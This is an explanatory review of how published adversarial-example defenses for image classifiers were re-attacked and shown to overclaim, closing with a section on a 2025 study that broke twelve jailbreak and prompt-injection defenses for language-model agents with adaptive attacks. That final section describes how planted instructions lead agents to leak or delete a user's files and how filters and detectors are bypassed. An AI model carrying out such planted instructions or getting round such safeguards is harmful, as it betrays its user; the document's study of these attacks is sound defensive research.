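| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A second kind of attack, then repeated | 5%, then 0% |

The second attack starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves back toward the original. It did not exist when Pang's team published, so they could not have used it to find the last few points. But the fall to 7% needed only an existing standard attack that ran to the end, so the problem was not a failure to adapt the attack to the defense.

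### Twelve of thirteen teams confirmed the results

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defenses and offered to share their attack code or the altered pictures. Twelve teams replied and confirmed that the evaluations were accurate. The thirteenth team did not answer the first message.

The attackers report these confirmations without printing the replies, but there are good reasons to believe them. For most of the defenses, the attackers used the original team's code, and in many cases its trained models too, which left less room for a dispute over a faulty copy than in the 2017 study of detectors. They also published their own attack code. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had already reached the same conclusion about The Odds are Odd, publishing a very similar attack in 2019.

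Turning a Weakness into a Strength left a standard operation out of its multi-step attack, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. The gradient is often tiny when a model is confident, and the attack then barely moves. Its team told the attackers that it had left the operation out on purpose. The defense itself used the same weak procedure, counting attack steps to estimate how far a picture was from a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues think the defense would probably have worked better with the standard version.

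### What written advice achieved

The four checks for masked gradients had been public since early 2018, and the longer guidelines followed a year later, too late for the Fourier paper from NeurIPS 2018. Many teams followed the advice in form by running adaptive attacks, plotting accuracy against the budget, and explaining why their gradients were sound.

Some of these teams overlooked problems that their own tests showed. The speech team's attack failed one of the four checks because it did not always succeed, even with no limit on the size of the change. The Fourier team claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 pixels changed, although changing 25 is enough to make people read a digit differently. The Mixup team's adaptive attack on its adversarially trained model did about as well as one that ignored the defense. The team had averaged the results of several failed attacks,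 when it should have averaged the gradient at each step.

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier studies of broken defenses were partly to blame, because they printed the final attack without the reasoning that led to it. (Carlini also blames weak incentives and a shortage of expert reviewers.) In their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues therefore describe their work on each defense from the first reading to the final attack, including attempts that failed. They ask readers not to treat the new attacks as templates, because for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust.

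A small flaw in an otherwise good evaluation made asymmetrical adversarial training look more robust than it was. The defense had a simple design, and the paper tested its parts separately and wrote an attack for the whole system. Tramèr and colleagues found no masked gradients. In one version, a classifier names a category and that category's detector then accepts or rejects the picture, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and that one detector. Once the original attack had fooled the classifier, it tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong categories, which wasted much of the small change it was allowed to make. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong category at a time, and accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

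## Re-testing many defenses with one common method

Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for almost every one of the thirteen defenses they tested. This breaks defenses convincingly, but the results depend on the attackers' skill and on which defenses they had time for. Other researchers have run one fixed procedure on many defenses. This takes less work, and because every defense faces the same test, it gives better evidence of how much the original papers overclaimed. It probably still underestimates the overclaiming, because a fixed procedure can miss weaknesses that someone who had studied the defense would find.

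### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get wrong results. They thought this happened because testers had to adjust their attacks by hand for every new defense. As an alternative, they proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose.

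Two of the four attacks are versions of the standard multi-step attack that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with steps of twice the budget. At set intervals, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result so far has stopped improving, the attack halves the step and continues from the best point found. This avoids the mistake in the ensemble diversity paper, where the steps were too small to cross the allowed range.

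The two versions maximize different quantities. One uses the usual training loss. A defense can stop this version just by multiplying all of the model's raw scores by a large number, which never changes an answer but, as with defensive distillation, shrinks the gradient to almost nothing. The other version uses a new loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{1st}}-s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

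Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the raw score of the correct category, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest raw score among the wrong categories, and $s_{\text{1st}}$ and $s_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong categories in turn.

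The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. AutoAttack counts a picture as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. On one network from the paper *Rethinking softmax cross entropy*, the attack with the usual loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while the attack with the new loss reduced it to 0.00%.

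Croce and Hein collected 58 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. They used the original trained networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained the models with the original code. For 49 of the models, the answer to a given picture is always the same. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the paper had claimed for 48 of these 49. The exception scored 52.84% against a claimed 52.81%, and its creators had started their attack from 180 different points. The median fall was 3.9 percentage points, but the falls varied widely:

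| Fall from the claimed accuracy | Number of models |
|---|---|
| No fall | 1 |
| Under 5 points | 27 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Over 30 points | 8 |

A stronger attack will usually lower any score a little, so not all of the 48 lower scores are breaks. The network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, went from 47.04% to 44.04% and kept nearly all of its protection. Thirteen models, however, fell by more than 10 points. Their median fall was 31 points, and six of them ended up with about 1% accuracy or less. The thirteen came from ten papers, of which ICLR had rejected two. The other eight had passed review at leading conferences.

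AutoAttack also lowered the accuracy of all nine models that make random choices while running, seven of them by more than 10 points. This is weaker evidence, because the nine models came from only three papers, and Croce and Hein had to estimate the claimed figures for six of them. Later accounts sometimes overstate the overall result. In a review in *AUTO-ART*, independent researcher Talluri (2026) writes that the overestimate was more than 10 points "in most cases", but it was that large in only 20 of 58.

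Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they tested, whereas AutoAttack greatly reduced the measured robustness of about a third of the models in Croce and Hein's study. The difference is partly due to the choice of defenses. Many of those models used variants of adversarial training, the method that has held up best, while Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses based on a variety of ideas. Croce and Hein also left out some defenses whose developers did not reply or could not provide a model or code. If those defenses were weaker than average, the study understates the problem.

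Four defenses appear in both studies, so AutoAttack can be compared with attacks designed by hand. The results were close for three of them. Both approaches reduced the accuracy of ensemble diversity and *Rethinking softmax cross entropy* to roughly 0%, and ME-Net without adversarial training scored 18% under AutoAttack and 15% under the hand-designed attack. On k-Winners Take All, AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy, but the hand-designed attack left only 0.16%. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defenses and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

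### A leaderboard that corrects its scores

A paper's accuracy figure normally stays the same after someone finds a better attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that updates its figures when this happens. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims and relied on outsiders to submit attacks, but they did not do so often enough. The RobustBench team therefore runs AutoAttack on every submitted model itself and invites outsiders to try stronger attacks. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" accuracy, the lowest that any evaluation has found.

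To have a model listed, researchers must have a public paper and share the model's checkpoint. If they have run AutoAttack, the team can list the model temporarily without a checkpoint, but it marks the result as unverified and may remove it later.

k-Winners Take All shows how a correction works. Its paper claimed 52.4%, and AutoAttack measured 18.50%. More than 10 points of that fall came from Square Attack alone, a warning sign of masked gradients. The team therefore ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, which lowered accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks. Even the corrected 7.40% was well above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues had reached on a network with the same defense, so "best known" on the leaderboard can lag behind what attackers have already published.

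A more recent correction changed the top of the rankings. MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that others have already trained adversarially. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that approximates the added operation's gradient, the technique from the ICLR 2018 study, lowered its score to 73.10%. In April 2026, RobustBench listed it second, behind the unmodified network, which scored 73.71%. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with a hundred categories, where MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% of the network it was built on. On the best available evidence, the addition made both networks slightly less robust.

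Other corrections are tiny. A newer attack called MALT lowered the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 defense from 42.67% to 42.66%. Croce and colleagues found that the results of the best and second-best attacks on the much-tested network of Mądry and colleagues differed by only 0.03 percentage points. When many independent attacks give almost the same figure, it is probably close to the true value, although they could all miss the same weakness.

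The leaderboard also gives readers a standard for judging new claims. The highest verified CIFAR-10 score rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71% in April 2026, a gain of 7 points in about five years. In 2020, *Adversarial interpolation training* claimed 68.7%, higher than the 2021 record, but its defense scored 36.45% against AutoAttack.

RobustBench covers only image classifiers, a few fixed perturbation budgets, and ordinary distortions such as blur and noise. It excludes defenses that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that, without a mathematical proof, such designs often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. But these designs failed most often among the ICLR 2018 defenses, so the leaderboard leaves out many of the papers most likely to be wrong.

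Defenses that run an optimization for each picture, often called test-time defenses, are especially hard to check. Defense-GAN is an early example. An attacker has to compute a gradient through the whole optimization, which is very difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation. No standard test worked across these defenses, and in 2021 Croce and colleagues named such a test as a possible next step for the leaderboard.

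Some newer defenses clean each picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many small steps. Kassis and colleagues showed at NeurIPS 2025, according to Talluri, that earlier tests of this approach computed the gradients wrongly and sampled too few of the defense's random choices. Correcting both errors made the measured robustness collapse, even when the defense took a majority vote over several runs.

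AutoAttack can miss weaknesses in ordinary classifiers too. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The problem was that one part of the loss had a much larger gradient than the other and pulled the search in a poor direction.

### Testing the attack instead of the defense

All of these studies show that an evaluation was wrong by finding a better attack, which can take a lot of work. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect a faulty evaluation without first breaking the defense. If an attack finds no adversarial example, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak. The test rules out robustness by altering the model so that it certainly has an adversarial example, and then checks whether the attack can find it.

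The test goes through these steps for each picture $x_c$:

1. Generate random variations of the picture. Some lie well inside the budget, at a distance of less than $\xi\epsilon$ from the original, where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. Others lie exactly at the edge, at distance $\epsilon$.
2. Keep the defended network as it is, except for its last layer. Train a new last layer to answer "0" for the original picture and the inner variations, and "1" for the variations at the edge.
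3. Check that the new network gets all of these pictures right. If it does, every variation at the edge is an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and gets a different answer from the original. If it doesn't, skip the picture.
4. Run the attack from the defense's own paper on the new network, with the same settings.

The score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try random changes, using about as many tries as the attack does. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show anything.

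A detector needs two versions of the test. In the first, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the second, one that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first version by luck, but it should have trouble with the second.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defenses, so this isn't a failure rate for the field. The other two defenses are more informative because nobody had yet shown a flaw in them.

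One of these was a method by Sarkar and colleagues that trains a network with guidance from a second "teacher" network. Their attack found the planted example for only 4% of pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues then found in the code that some of the network's internal statistics, which should stay fixed after training, were changing during the attack. They froze the statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, and the attack then found the planted example for every picture. On the real defense, the corrected attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 60.15% to at most 1%.

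The other defense was a detector by Yang and colleagues that examines the network's inner layers. They had evaluated it with an attack that tried to fool only the classifier. That attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also makes the inner layers respond as they would to an ordinary picture. It scored 0.99 on the test and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

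Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One was for EMPIR, the defense in which three networks vote. Its attack was sound, but the researchers had set it to move away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack could push it back to the right answer. The test can't detect this mistake because its altered network always classifies the original picture correctly. The other was for a defense by Zhang and Wang. The test was too easy in that case, since random changes found the planted examples more than 75% of the time. AutoAttack had already lowered that defense's accuracy under attack from 60.6% to 36.64%, which is a good reason to use both methods.

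The test can also fail an attack that is good enough to break a defense. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these thirteen defenses still scored below 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that even stronger attacks exist. The test may instead have been too hard, since its difficulty depends on the tester's choices, such as how many inner and edge variations to use. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds, then comparing the attack with random changes. This gives researchers who test their own defense some room to make the test too easy.

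The standard version of the test assumes that the network's last layer is a weighted sum. Researchers have to adapt it for other designs, which may be very hard or impossible for some, such as classifiers that model how each category generates its pictures. Still, defense authors can run the test themselves, and conferences could require defenses to pass it before accepting a paper.

### Checking whether a detector's claim is plausible

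Readers can sometimes find reasons to doubt a claim without running any code, by working out what else would have to be true. For example, Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust at a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust at ε/2, if computing time is unlimited. Many researchers had assumed that rejecting an altered picture is much easier than classifying it correctly.

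A detector is robust on a picture $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the right label and, for every altered picture within ε, either rejects it or gives the right label. A classifier can use this detector to label an altered picture $\hat x$ that lies within ε/2 of $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

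The search always succeeds, because the original picture $x$ is itself within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other picture $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

So $x'$ is within the detector's budget, and since the detector accepts it, its label must be right. Nobody can search all those pictures, so the classifier is impractical. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If that is right, a claim about a detector should be as surprising as the equivalent claim about a classifier.

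For example, Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their CIFAR-10 detector was 75% accurate against attacks with a total change ($\ell_2$ distance) of up to 2.9. This implies that a classifier exists that is 75% accurate against changes of up to 1.45. The best known classifier was 30% accurate at that distance, so either they had made a huge, unreported advance in robust classification or their figure was wrong.

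Most papers don't report accuracy in this form, so Tramèr often had to derive it. Raghuram and colleagues presented a detector at ICML 2021 whose network misclassified 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The detector wrongly rejected up to 20% of ordinary pictures and missed up to 19% of attacks with a total change of 4. Even if none of these errors overlap, it handles at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56% of pictures correctly. The best classifier scored 10% against attacks with half that total change. Raghuram and colleagues also claimed robustness to changes of 8.9 on handwritten digits, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker allowed that much change can often turn one digit into another.

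Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier better than the best one known, and none of the papers mentioned this. Nine of the implied classifiers exceeded the best known accuracy by more than 10 points and the other three by 2, 4 and 7 points, so his description of them as far better than the state of the art doesn't fit all 12. Most of the papers had tested only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about the worst possible attack. Some of the researchers might reply that they never claimed that much, as the local intrinsic dimensionality team replied in 2018.

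Defenses with mathematical proofs support the idea that detection lets a model withstand changes about twice as large. One classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 4/255, and one detector was provably robust on 37% at 8/255. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because unlimited computing time would certainly help with proofs but may not help with robustness itself.

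The check works only when a paper reports enough to calculate an accuracy and when the size of a change is a true distance. It doesn't cover stickers placed on part of a picture, for instance, because researchers usually measure these by the area they cover, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The result also depends on how good the best known classifier is at the time. A false claim can also pass. The Odds are Odd passed because its results implied a classifier with 66% accuracy at a budget where the best known one had 79%, but it had caught none of the adversarial examples in the 2020 study.

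## Two broken defenses accepted at a leading security conference

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had published defensive distillation in 2016, accepted AI-Guardian in 2023 and Sabre in 2024. Nicholas Carlini broke both. In each case, reviewers could have seen that something was wrong by looking carefully at the axis of a graph they had been given, whereas Tramèr's check on detectors takes a proof and some knowledge of the best classifiers.

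### What the two teams claimed

Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, built their defense out of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone trains into a model and that a particular pattern in the input sets off. Backdoors are normally a way to attack a model, but here the defender plants one and keeps it secret. The defender trains a model $f$ to label ordinary pictures correctly and to give a wrong label, according to a fixed scheme, whenever the secret pattern covers certain pixels. A 3 with the pattern on it might always come out as a 7. The server adds the pattern to every picture it receives, runs the model, and translates the answer back:

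$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big),\qquad t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z$$

$Z$ is the pattern, $M$ is a mask that is 1 where the original pixel stays and 0 where the pattern replaces it, and $P$ is the scheme that swaps the labels. An attacker who can study $f$ but doesn't know the three secrets may find a change that fools $f$, but the hope is that it won't fool $g$. Zhu and colleagues reported that the defense cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2%, with a 0.9% decline in accuracy on unaltered data and almost no extra running time. The limitations they listed are that the owner has to keep the pattern secure and that the defense has no theoretical guarantee.

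Diallo and Patras (2024) took the older approach of cleaning the input before classifying it. Their defense, Sabre, filters the input by frequency, and a neural network then reconstructs the input from what is left. They claimed that Sabre gives protection in the white-box setting.

### Numbers that arithmetic rules out

Diallo and Patras plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). According to Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, the plot showed more than 60% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, above the usual 0.3.

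No defense can score 60% there. Any pixel value $x_i$ between 0 and 1 satisfies $|x_i-0.5|\le 0.5$, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can set every pixel of every picture to 0.5. All the pictures then become the same gray square, and the classifier has nothing left to tell them apart. Suppose it answers "category $k$" to the gray square with probability $q_k$, and a share $p_k$ of the test pictures belongs to category $k$. Its accuracy is

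$$\sum_k p_k\,q_k\;\le\;\max_k p_k.$$

With ten equally common categories, the right-hand side is 10%. MNIST's digits are not quite equally common, so the ceiling there is slightly higher. The bound holds for any probabilities $q_k$, so it applies however the defense works, even if it makes random choices. The gray square is an allowed attack, so if accuracy in a test is 60%, the attacks used were weaker than painting the picture gray.

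Verma and Swami's plot for error-correcting codes had violated the same limit. By then, Carlini and his co-authors had published the rule twice.

The Sabre paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. Diallo and Patras replied that the defense removes noise from the input, which had raised the accuracy. Carlini answered that, in that case, doing nothing would be a stronger attack than the ones they had run. Noise removal may well explain the 94% figure, but the figure still doesn't measure robustness.

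The AI-Guardian graph extended to larger budgets. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, reports that its largest budget was 2.0, twice the whole range of a pixel, and that attacks at that budget succeeded no more than 30% of the time. (His 2024 post puts the budget at 2.5.) At a budget of 1.0, an attacker can already replace any picture with any other, such as a 3 with a 7, and a larger budget adds nothing. The success rate should therefore reach 100% by then. On the same graph, one of the self-adjusting attacks that AutoAttack uses succeeded 20% of the time at 0.75 and less than 10% of the time at 1.0, although every change allowed at 0.75 is also allowed at 1.0.

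Zhu and colleagues also reported that attackers who could overwrite the central 90% of a picture succeeded less than 15% of the time. Carlini called this "exceptionally unlikely" in 2023 and impossible in 2024. For handwritten digits, "impossible" is close to right, because nearly every digit lies entirely inside that area and the attacker can replace it with a different digit. The result is an ordinary picture, so a classifier that is accurate on ordinary pictures has to label it as the new digit.

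### How AI-Guardian broke

Zhu and colleagues argued that the secret pattern exists only on the server, so an attacker would have to hack the server to get it. Under the 2019 guidelines, anyone who relies on a secret should show that an attacker can't extract it by sending queries, and Zhu and colleagues had not tried to show this.

Carlini recovered all three secrets without breaking into the server. The pattern overwrites some pixels, so changing one of those pixels in the input has no effect on the output. Testing the pixels one at a time reveals the mask, which marks the overwritten ones, and takes one query per pixel plus one, or 785 queries for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels. Finding the label scheme takes no queries to the defended model, because training made it much easier to push the undefended model from a category to its secret partner than to any other category. To find the pattern,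 he searched for the one that makes the undefended model's answers match those of the defended model, reusing the queries he had already made.

He tried this on 100 models he had trained with different secrets, and it recovered the secrets every time. On the models Zhu and colleagues released, at a budget of 0.25, the attack produced a chosen wrong label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. Carlini summarizes this as a fall from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% seems to be the share of targeted attempts that failed, so it overstates the defense's robustness.

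The language model GPT-4 wrote all the code for the attack from Carlini's instructions. He is sure he could have written it faster himself, and he says breaking the defense required no new ideas.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack fools their defense, gave Carlini their source code, and commented on his drafts. They could have argued more narrowly that the attack, as Carlini describes it, would not work unchanged against a server that returns only the winning label. The attack uses the defended model's full list of scores, which Carlini treats as visible to the attacker, and such a server would reveal much less. But a claim limited to such servers would be much weaker than the one the conference accepted.

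### Three versions of Sabre

Sabre's problem was in its test code, which computed the attack's gradient as if the cleaning step returned its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues had introduced this approximation for steps that block the gradient. Sabre's cleaning step had a usable gradient, so the approximation discarded information that the attack needed. Carlini removed the approximation by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0% (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024).

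Diallo and Patras told Carlini that the code they had released was incomplete, and they published a new version. It contained a step, missing from their paper, that rounds the input values, more coarsely when the attacker's budget is larger. Rounding makes the gradient useless to an attacker unless it is approximated, and this time the test code left the approximation out. Carlini added it, again with one line of code, and broke the second version.

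Diallo and Patras defended leaving the rounding out of the paper, saying that it wasn't fundamental to their method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini replied that if the defense needs the rounding, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the defense should have survived without it. His argument is decisive for anyone judging the published paper, because the reviewers approved the defense without the rounding, and that version scores 0%.

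After the second break, Diallo and Patras said the fix needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. They did not send code for the adjustment, describe it, or point to where the paper described it. Carlini wrote to them six times in six weeks. He then asked the conference's program chairs for help, but several rounds of messages produced nothing new. He published his results on May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference, but Sabre stayed on the program.

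The third version arrived at the end of May, after the conference. It changed about 300 lines of code, and the paper described none of these changes either. Carlini broke this version by disabling one line.

Nearly everything known about this exchange comes from Carlini, who took part in it and was plainly annoyed, although he does report the other side's arguments. His measurements are much easier to trust than his account of the correspondence, because he printed the lines he changed for the first two breaks, and anyone with the code can repeat those measurements. He grants that research code is often buggy, especially after someone tidies it up for release. The first bug could easily have been an honest mistake by people who had read that they should use the approximation and applied it in the wrong place. Reviewers could have noticed that something was wrong with the test, because the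 plot showed 60% where 10% was the limit, even though they can't be expected to find a misplaced line of code.

### What the reviewers missed, and why

Carlini argued in 2024 that the papers were accepted because the reviewers either couldn't do the job correctly or were too overworked to do it. He was uneasy about saying so because reviewers are volunteers, and several people he respects had tried to talk him out of publishing. He accepts that most security defenses eventually get broken, but writes that the attacks that break them usually contain some new idea.

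Carlini infers the reviewers' shortcomings from the outcome, which doesn't show who the reviewers were, what they asked, or how many other flawed defenses they rejected in the same two years. The two papers are also not a representative sample. Carlini picked AI-Guardian because a top security conference had accepted it and because it was "obviously insecure." The two cases show that a paper with an impossible number in its main graph can pass review at a leading conference, and that this happened again a year after Carlini had urged the same conference to improve its process. They don't show how often it happens. The defenses from ICLR 2018 are better evidence of the frequency, and they suggest that security conferences are not unusual.

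In 2020 Carlini had offered a more general explanation, a shortage of qualified reviewers. He estimated that 50 to 100 defenses were submitted to each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. He argued that with so many, a few are bound to reach reviewers who have never tried to break a defense, and some of those will be accepted by luck.

A made-up example gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose a conference receives 75 defenses, assigns three reviewers to each, and each reviewer has an even chance of lacking experience with attacks. The chance that all three lack it is $(1/2)^3=1/8$, so about nine papers get no experienced reviewer. Another 28 or so get exactly one, whom the other two can outvote. The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

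| Share of reviewers without attack experience | Papers out of 75 with no experienced reviewer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 9.4 |
| 80% | 38.4 |

The calculation treats reviewers as randomly chosen. Real conferences try to match papers to experts, which should lower the numbers. But when organizers misjudge a paper's subject, for example by treating a defense as a signal processing paper, they may pick three unsuitable reviewers at once.

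Carlini's count is now more than six years old, but in 2023 he wrote that researchers were still publishing hundreds of defenses every year. In a weblog post, Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that the field had produced over 9,000 papers and was still having a very hard time finding defenses that work.

The number of people who could check these defenses has grown too. By 2024 Carlini thought that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could break them, and he was baffled that dozens weren't trying. If he is right, a shortage of qualified people no longer explains much about why flawed defenses get published. The remaining question is whether conferences send defense papers to the people who can judge them.

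Lack of experience also explains some failures better than others. It fits asymmetrical adversarial training, whose careful evaluation had one subtle flaw. AI-Guardian and Sabre had flaws that someone who has never attacked a model could catch with a short list of rules: accuracy under attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy, a larger attack budget can't help the defender, and at half the pixel range a ten-category classifier does no better than chance. Carlini and colleagues had published such a list in 2019. Either the reviewers didn't know about it or they didn't have time to use it. Having more experts would help with the first problem more than the second.

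### Why a bold claim may help a paper through

Carlini compares a robust defense to a proof that P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science that most researchers expect nobody to prove true. A reviewer who knew no theory would still find such a proof suspicious and ask for an expert. Reviewers don't seem as suspicious of claims of robustness, and Carlini guesses that this is because people don't realize how hard robustness is to achieve.

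Bold claims may even help a paper get accepted. In 2020 Carlini complained that, as far as he could tell, authors could get a defense accepted only by claiming that it works in every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He said that good papers claiming protection against a more limited attacker never got in. He would rather have seen modest results that held up than "groundbreaking" ones that were clearly wrong.

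Flawed defenses may get accepted because reviewers judge a new defense partly by comparing its accuracy with that of earlier ones. Sabre's plot, for example, compared it with adversarial training and an undefended model. But a stronger attack lowers the accuracy a team can report, so the defense with the weakest test tends to look best. Zhu and colleagues also reported robustness with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, whereas Mądry and colleagues had given up about eight points on CIFAR-10 to get theirs. That looks like a long-awaited breakthrough to anyone who hasn't followed the field closely enough to doubt it.

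Inflated results add to the problem of inexperienced reviewers, as the made-up conference can show. Suppose 60 of the 75 defenses are flawed, and an experienced reviewer always stops a flawed one. If each paper has three reviewers, and each reviewer has an even chance of lacking experience, 7.5 flawed papers on average get past them, alongside the 15 sound ones. If the conference accepts both kinds at the same rate, a third of the defenses it publishes are flawed. If inflated results make the flawed ones twice as likely to be accepted, the share rises to half.

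The evidence for this is thin: Carlini's impressions from years of reading and breaking these papers, and a plausible mechanism. Testing it would mean comparing reviewers' scores for flawed and sound defenses, including rejected ones. Carlini's account of narrower papers that never get accepted is also hard to reconcile with the cascade adversarial training paper, which claimed only 16% accuracy and still appeared at ICLR in 2018.

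## Twelve language model defenses re-attacked in 2025

As language models came into wide use, many researchers who had worked on image classifiers turned to two new kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a model's user tries to make it produce something its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and an agent (a language model that can use tools such as a mailbox or calendar) reads them while working for someone else and carries them out. Jailbreaks mostly endanger the public, while prompt injections endanger the agent's user, whose files the agent might leak or delete.

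In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-attacked twelve defenses against these two problems. Most of the original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success, but the new attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. The fourteen researchers include Carlini and Tramèr from the earlier studies, and several work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They posted the paper in October 2025, and USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference, has since accepted it.

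### Four families, and one left out

The twelve defenses fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** The developer adds text to what the model reads. Spotlighting puts markers between trusted and untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that a computer search has tuned to block known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of prompt injection. Circuit Breakers uses training to stop jailbreaks.
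- **Filtering.** A second, usually much smaller model inspects the text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. The study tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, the instructions must have come from the untrusted text.

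As in the 2020 study, the attackers chose defenses to cover a range of techniques, so the result isn't a failure rate for the field. The standard for inclusion was also looser than in 2020. Prompt sandwiching comes from a web guide, Model Armor is a commercial product, and Protect AI published its detector as a downloadable model.

They also skipped a class of defenses they call "plan-then-execute," in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions can't add a new action. Nasr and colleagues explain that attacks on such a system would be guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios, and that these defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Both points are fair, but because the study left out the designs most likely to withstand attack, a reader who sees only the headline result could wrongly conclude that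 no defense works.

### Near zero, then above 90%

Seven of the defenses protect agents without changing the underlying model. Nasr and colleagues tested these and MetaSecAlign on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, travel bookings and files. They first ran a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, then an automated search that repeatedly revised its attacks based on the system's responses, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

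| Defense | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
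| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

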